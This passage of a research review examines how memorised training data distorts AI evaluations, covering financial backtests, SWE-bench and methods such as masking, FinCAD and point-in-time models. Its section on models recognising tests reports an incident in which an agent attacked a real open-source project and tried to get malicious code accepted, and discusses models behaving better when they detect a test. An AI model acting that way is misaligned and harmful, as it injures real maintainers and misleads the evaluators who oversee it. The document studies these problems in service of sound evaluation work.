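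A second test therefore forbade only knowledge from after the forecast date. The models failed again, but this test can't distinguish look-ahead bias from what Eliseev and Seleznev call *context bias*. A model's training data contains far more about the background to 2008 than about the background to next year, so the model may forecast the past better without having memorised any outcome. In at least one clear case of look-ahead bias, Qwen3 forecast inflation from August 2008 and cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

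### Memorised coding benchmarks

The same problem affects SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents. It consists of 2,294 real problem reports from public software projects. For each one, an agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Researchers mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of 500 reports. The reports and their solutions are public, so a model may have read them during pre-training.

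*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested recall by giving models a project's name and the text of an issue report, but none of the code, and asking which file needed changing. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, such as pandas and NumPy. Those outside projects are also popular, so models have probably been trained on a lot of their code.

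In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real solution had changed and asked the models to write them again. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the real solution exactly, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

A model can reach the 53% with clues in the report and general familiarity with a project. Memory of particular reports probably accounts for some of the other 23 points, but some projects also have more predictable file names than others. RefactorBench, another comparison set, is less useful because its task descriptions give a model much less information, averaging 15 tokens against 451 in SWE-bench Verified.

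These tests don't show how much memory raises SWE-bench scores, because recalling a file name is not the same as fixing a bug. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this by comparing original and disguised projects from before and after the models' release dates. The software used to disguise them rewords the bug report, renames the project's files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders the code and rewrites the part near the bug. When it reorders or rewrites code, it runs the project's tests to check that the bug is still there and everything else still works.

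On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Success rates held up on newer tasks, created after the models' release. By the logic of the double comparison, memory therefore contributed roughly 6 to 14 points. The disguise also removes legitimate help, since a name like "query" tells a programmer what a function does and a replacement like "ledger" is misleading. But if losing that help had caused the lower scores, success rates on the new tasks should have fallen too.

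The estimate is still rough. Chen and colleagues describe benchmarks of new tasks as limited in scale, so a small drop on those tasks could have gone unnoticed. The disguise also made agents do more work on the new tasks, so not all of the extra work on old tasks was due to lost memory.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that models often answered questions about software projects by recalling material from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and some answers were nearly word-for-word copies. Accuracy fell substantially when the prompt told the models to ignore their internal knowledge. The copied answers are better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy, because that instruction could also discourage a model from using ordinary programming knowledge.

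High scores are still informative. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* that Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on SWE-bench, and he defends the benchmark as a reliable guide to coding ability. He says most people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems. Much of that code is new and private, so memory of old problem reports can't explain why the systems are useful. But a benefit of up to 14 points could change the ranking of two models whose scores are close.

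### Discovering a method or remembering it

In a test of discovery, a single remembered idea can matter more than hundreds of remembered bug fixes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of training a language model. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

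Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the method. Despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

The newer models probably knew the method and were also more capable in general, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. Testing all four on an invention that none of them knows would show how much of the improvement is due to ability. The result also shows that knowing about a method is not enough to reproduce its full benefit.

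Tests of this kind don't stay useful for long, because once a model's training text includes the invention, they measure how well the model can carry out a known idea.

### Models that recognise a test

Training text also describes how researchers test AI systems, so a model may recognise a test it has never seen. This matters most in tests of harmful behaviour, because a model could behave better if the scenario appears to be monitored, or worse if it appears to be fictional.

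Suppose a model recognises a share $s$ of tests as tests. If it attacks other people's systems at rate $a_T$ when it recognises a test and at rate $a_N$ when it doesn't, the tester sees

$$s\,a_T + (1-s)\,a_N.$$

A model that never recognises a test and attacks 10% of the time has a measured attack rate of 10%. A model that recognises 60% of tests, never attacks in those, and attacks in 10% of the others has a measured attack rate of 4%. The second model looks much safer, but the two would be equally dangerous in real use.

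The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* (2026) on a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. According to the report, the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, lists 19 instances of unauthorised action on the internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious instance, Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by attacking a real open-source project. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

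AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

The replay is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. It doesn't rule the idea out, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may also treat the statement about a real person as part of the fiction.

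Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both. Comparing only the runs with no mention of a test would not fully separate these explanations, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a test. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Good behaviour that depends on telling tests from real systems is therefore unreliable, because a model can mistake either for the other.

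Testers can run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test, just as they can run a backtest with and without names. These signs might include an obviously invented company, an empty email history or a password left in plain view. If behaviour changes when the signs are removed, the original result was partly a reaction to the test. An unchanged result doesn't rule this out, because the model may have responded to a sign that the tester missed. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem because the requests are real, but the dangerous situations that these tests examine are rare in them.

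## Restricting what a model can draw on

A tester who finds that an agent is answering from memory can try to stop it in several ways. Some methods change the instructions, the input or how the answer is calculated, to keep the knowledge out of the answer while leaving it in the model. Training only on older text keeps the knowledge out of the weights, and unlearning is an attempt to remove it after training.

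### Telling the model to ignore later events

Instructing a model not to use certain knowledge is easy, but it has failed in several financial tests. In Sarkar and Vafa's *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), a model given earnings calls from 2019 still named COVID-19 as a risk. Ren and colleagues report that models trained only on earlier text avoided this problem. They also describe *The Memorization Problem* (2025), in which Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could recall exact economic figures and share returns from before their cutoff, even when instructed not to.

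Instructions work better when the question is directly about the forbidden fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that assigned an earlier cutoff to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. A prompt succeeded if it moved the model's answer towards what was true or expected at the assigned date.

| What the question asks for | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
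| The meaning of a word | What is "TikTok"? (cutoff around 2010) | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that its usual answer depends on events after 2018. An agent asked to decide, as of 2019, whether to buy an airline's shares has the same problem, because its task doesn't mention the pandemic either.

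Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48%, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But asking an ordinary model to reason can lower its accuracy. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4o's correct answers from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. GPT-4o got 66.4% right when it was told to restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates in another.

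These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-4o, given the same instruction in both studies, scored 14% in the first and 57% in the second by the original measure, which counts any change of answer as a success. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the gap.

They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two added sentences. However, "no" was always the right answer, so a model that gave it every time would have scored 100%. A denial also doesn't show that the knowledge has no effect, since an agent could deny knowing about the pandemic and still avoid airline shares.

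### Removing names and dates

Masking makes it harder for the model to connect a case with what it remembers. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could work out masked company names and dates from small clues. A few ordinary details are often enough to identify a company. Suppose there are 4,000 listed companies, and a text reveals an industry that fits one company in 40, and a region and a size that each fit one in 10. If these details are independent, an average of $4{,}000/(40 \times 10 \times 10) = 1$ company fits all three.

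Removing more details from a text makes a model less likely to recognise the company it describes, but also removes legitimate evidence. An analyst in 2019 knew what Apple sold and who its competitors were, but a model reading about "Company 1" may not. Losing this information sometimes helps, since Glasserman and Lin found that hiding names reduced distraction.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested masking on 11 open models that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index. It ranked the models by performance in 2010–2020, which the training data covered, and again in 2025, after every model's cutoff. Removing the effect of memory should bring the two rankings closer together, but replacing names with placeholders lowered their average rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.55, and a more forceful instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.48.

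The test puts masking at a disadvantage because the prompt still included dates and prices, which could identify the fund. With only 11 models, a few changes in rank can also change the correlation a lot. A developer can check a mask more directly by asking the model to name the company and the date. A correct answer shows that the mask failed, though a wrong answer doesn't prove that it worked.

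### Subtracting memory from the answer

Li and colleagues' own method, FinCAD, changes how the model chooses each token. A model first gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model on two prompts. One contains the market data, and the other contains only the share, the date, the task and an instruction meant to bring out memory. It then combines the two sets of scores:

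$$P = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{memory}}\big).$$

The method has four steps.

1. **Find the memory prompt.** A program tries different instructions on up to 200 past share-price movements from 2005–2015. It keeps the one that best helps the model recall whether a share rose or fell.
2. **Measure the memory.** The model continues the phrase "After [date], [share] stock went". The program compares the probabilities of "up" and "down" and calculates their entropy $H$, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split.
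3. **Set the strength.** The program repeats the measurement for the same share on 12 other dates, which gives an average $\bar H$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Up to a fixed cap, the strength is
$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max} \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right) \times \max\!\left(0, \frac{\bar H - H}{\Delta}\right),$$
where $\alpha_{\max}$ sets the scale, and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta$ adjust for the model. A model that is equally sure on every date probably has a general opinion of the company, so FinCAD subtracts little. If it is unusually sure about one date, FinCAD subtracts more.
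4. **Write the answer.** FinCAD combines the scores, picks a token, adds it to both prompts and repeats.

The formula doesn't simply delete the memory. Suppose the data favour selling by 0.5 logits, memory favours buying by 2, and the two effects add.

| Case | Score for buying minus selling | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.5 | 38% |
| Ordinary answer | 1.5 | 82% |
| $\alpha = 1$, memory prompt favours buying by 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
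| $\alpha = 1$, memory prompt favours buying by 4 | −1.0 | 27% |

In the third row, the calculation is $2 \times 1.5 - 2 = 1$, which is twice the effect of the data plus the full effect of memory. FinCAD has given the data more weight without removing any of memory's effect. That effect cancels out only in the last row, where it is twice as strong under the memory prompt as under the ordinary prompt. Even then, the doubled weight on the data makes the model more inclined to sell than it would be with no memory.

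Much therefore depends on the memory prompts, and it is unclear how good they were. For three of the five main models, the search kept its starting instruction. The winning prompt for Starling-7B is about a company buying a rival and doesn't mention memory.

Li and colleagues tested the five models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, on five well-known shares. With FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B's returns for 2010–2020 fell by an average of 45%. In its Nvidia test, $100,000 grew to $237,000 instead of $1.09 million. The largest average fall for any model was 67%, but Llama-3.1-8B's returns rose by 27%, mainly because of Apple. In the comparison of 11 models, FinCAD raised the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.85, although the improvement disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B.

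Any disturbance that makes an agent hold less Nvidia will lower its returns in a decade when Nvidia soared, so lower returns don't prove that FinCAD removed memory. Subtracting the scores produced by an irrelevant prompt, at the same strength, would be a useful control. The 2025 results don't settle the matter either, since Phi-4's returns stayed the same only because $\alpha$ was zero every day. On general benchmarks with a fixed $\alpha$, four models stayed within 1.7 points of their usual average or improved, while DeepSeek-7B lost 21 points on school mathematics.

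FinCAD also needs access to the model's logits. The earlier *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) instead guides the model's answer with two extra models, one trained on text the main model should forget and the other on text it should retain.

### Training only on text from before a date

A *point-in-time model* trains only on text from before a chosen date, so if the text is dated correctly, the model cannot recall later outcomes. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a version at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 separate models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens, using roughly 2,000 GPU hours per model.

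Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. Their 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size. It nearly matched Gemma on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but scored much lower on harder science questions (35.1% against 54.9%).

That 11-point gap is sizeable, but it is weak evidence of how much a cutoff hurts performance, because the 2024 version was trained on text up to December 2024. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in training. The main drawback of imposing a cutoff is that researchers have to build the model themselves, and can't afford to build one nearly as capable as the leading models. After further training to follow instructions, Kelly and colleagues' model scored only 31% on an instruction-following test.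 It can also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for most agent tasks.

Researchers can still use small models to measure how much knowledge of the future helps. Yan and colleagues had their models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. When the previous year's model rated each headline, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. When the 2024 model rated every headline, the figure was 33.0. The models had the same design and about the same amount of training, so later text probably accounts for most of the difference. Kelly and colleagues' base model improved similarly in this test, from 29.6 to 32.7. In their own experiment, which built portfolios from the model's internal representations of news, later text brought no clear benefit.

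Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by when a crawler had copied them, which guards against wrong dates. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

Later training can still introduce knowledge of later events, because ordinary example conversations come from people and models that know about them. Kelly and colleagues filtered such examples for references to later events. Yan and colleagues built new examples whose wording, apart from common words such as conjunctions, had to come from a document of the right year. However, a current model wrote the questions, so its knowledge of later events could still have influenced the choice of topics.

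### Models built on historical text

Old books and journals have no crawl date to show that their text predates a cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. The model still produced facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to library records that dated a journal by the year it began, which had let later volumes through the filter.

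*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Later information can enter such a collection through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, among other routes. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Measured leaks are rare, partly because the models contain little factual knowledge. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM gave correct details for at most 0.6% of the events after its cutoff and only about 20% of those before it. For talkie, the figures were 0.9% and 53%.

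Training only on old text makes a model much less capable. On a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday scene, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. TypewriterLM scored 36.1%. Unfamiliar language explains some of this, since TypewriterLM gained about four points when the researchers rewrote suitable scenes in older English, while a modern model lost 12. Scanning errors also matter. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Other languages may have even less old text available. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish collection of 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

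Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether such a model, limited to what was known in 1911, could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would mean little if the training text contained even one misdated physics journal. Current models are also too weak for a failure to tell us much. When shown examples of Python, historical models have managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a 1911 cutoff would leave less text.

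### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common approach is to train it further on two sets of text, one to keep and one to forget, and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}.$$

Each $L$ on the right measures how badly the model predicts its corresponding text. Training therefore preserves the model's predictions on the first set and worsens them on the second, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens the forgetting. Other methods edit the weights that seem to store a particular fact.

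The knowledge often returns because unlearning can lower a model's score on the chosen sentences without removing the fact behind them. In the terms used by Li and Zhao's group, unlearning may shrink the outward boundary, which covers the phrasings a tester tried, and leave the parametric boundary almost unchanged. Another phrasing, a hint in the context or a little further training can then bring the answer back.

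Making a model forget something more thoroughly tends to damage related knowledge, because facts share weights. A developer who wants a model to forget COVID-19 has to weaken links between viruses, vaccines and travel bans, which the model also needs to answer questions about the 2003 SARS outbreak.

Unlearning is even harder when the model must forget everything after a given date. Nobody can list everything that depends on the pandemic, as the Olympics question shows, and the facts to be forgotten change with every decision. A ten-year backtest with monthly decisions would need 120 versions of the model. Li and colleagues consider unlearning impractical for comparing trading models because of this, and because it also requires curated data and could damage related knowledge.

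### Which method suits which purpose

For simulated customers and fictional characters, an instruction combined with a separate check of each answer is usually enough, because an occasional leak does little harm. For historical research, the best choice depends on the task. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world of 1831–1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at giving authentic answers a high probability, but commercial models wrote better answers of their own. A historian could use a model trained on historical text to study how likely a phrase or opinion was, and a commercial model to draft a plausible letter.

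A point-in-time model can show whether news contains a useful trading signal, because the model has no knowledge of later events. Such models are weak, so *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats their results as a conservative lower bound. These results can't show how well a stronger agent would trade, so the agent that will handle the money still needs a live test. Masking and FinCAD are more useful for checking an existing backtest. If profits vanish with either method, memory is one possible cause, and the developer should investigate before trusting the result.

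Tests of discovery require a model trained only on text written before the discovery. Unlearning is better suited to a narrow, fixed body of material, such as private records, when retraining the whole model would be too expensive. Even then, the developer should test whether other phrasings or brief further training bring the material back.

An agent with tools can also undo any of these restrictions by looking up what the model doesn't know. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents collect their own data from the web and build backtests that were supposed to respect a cutoff date. In 10 of the 25 sessions that delivered the strategy the user wanted, the agent failed to keep its data within the cutoff. The harness therefore has to limit searches, files and databases to the same date as the model.
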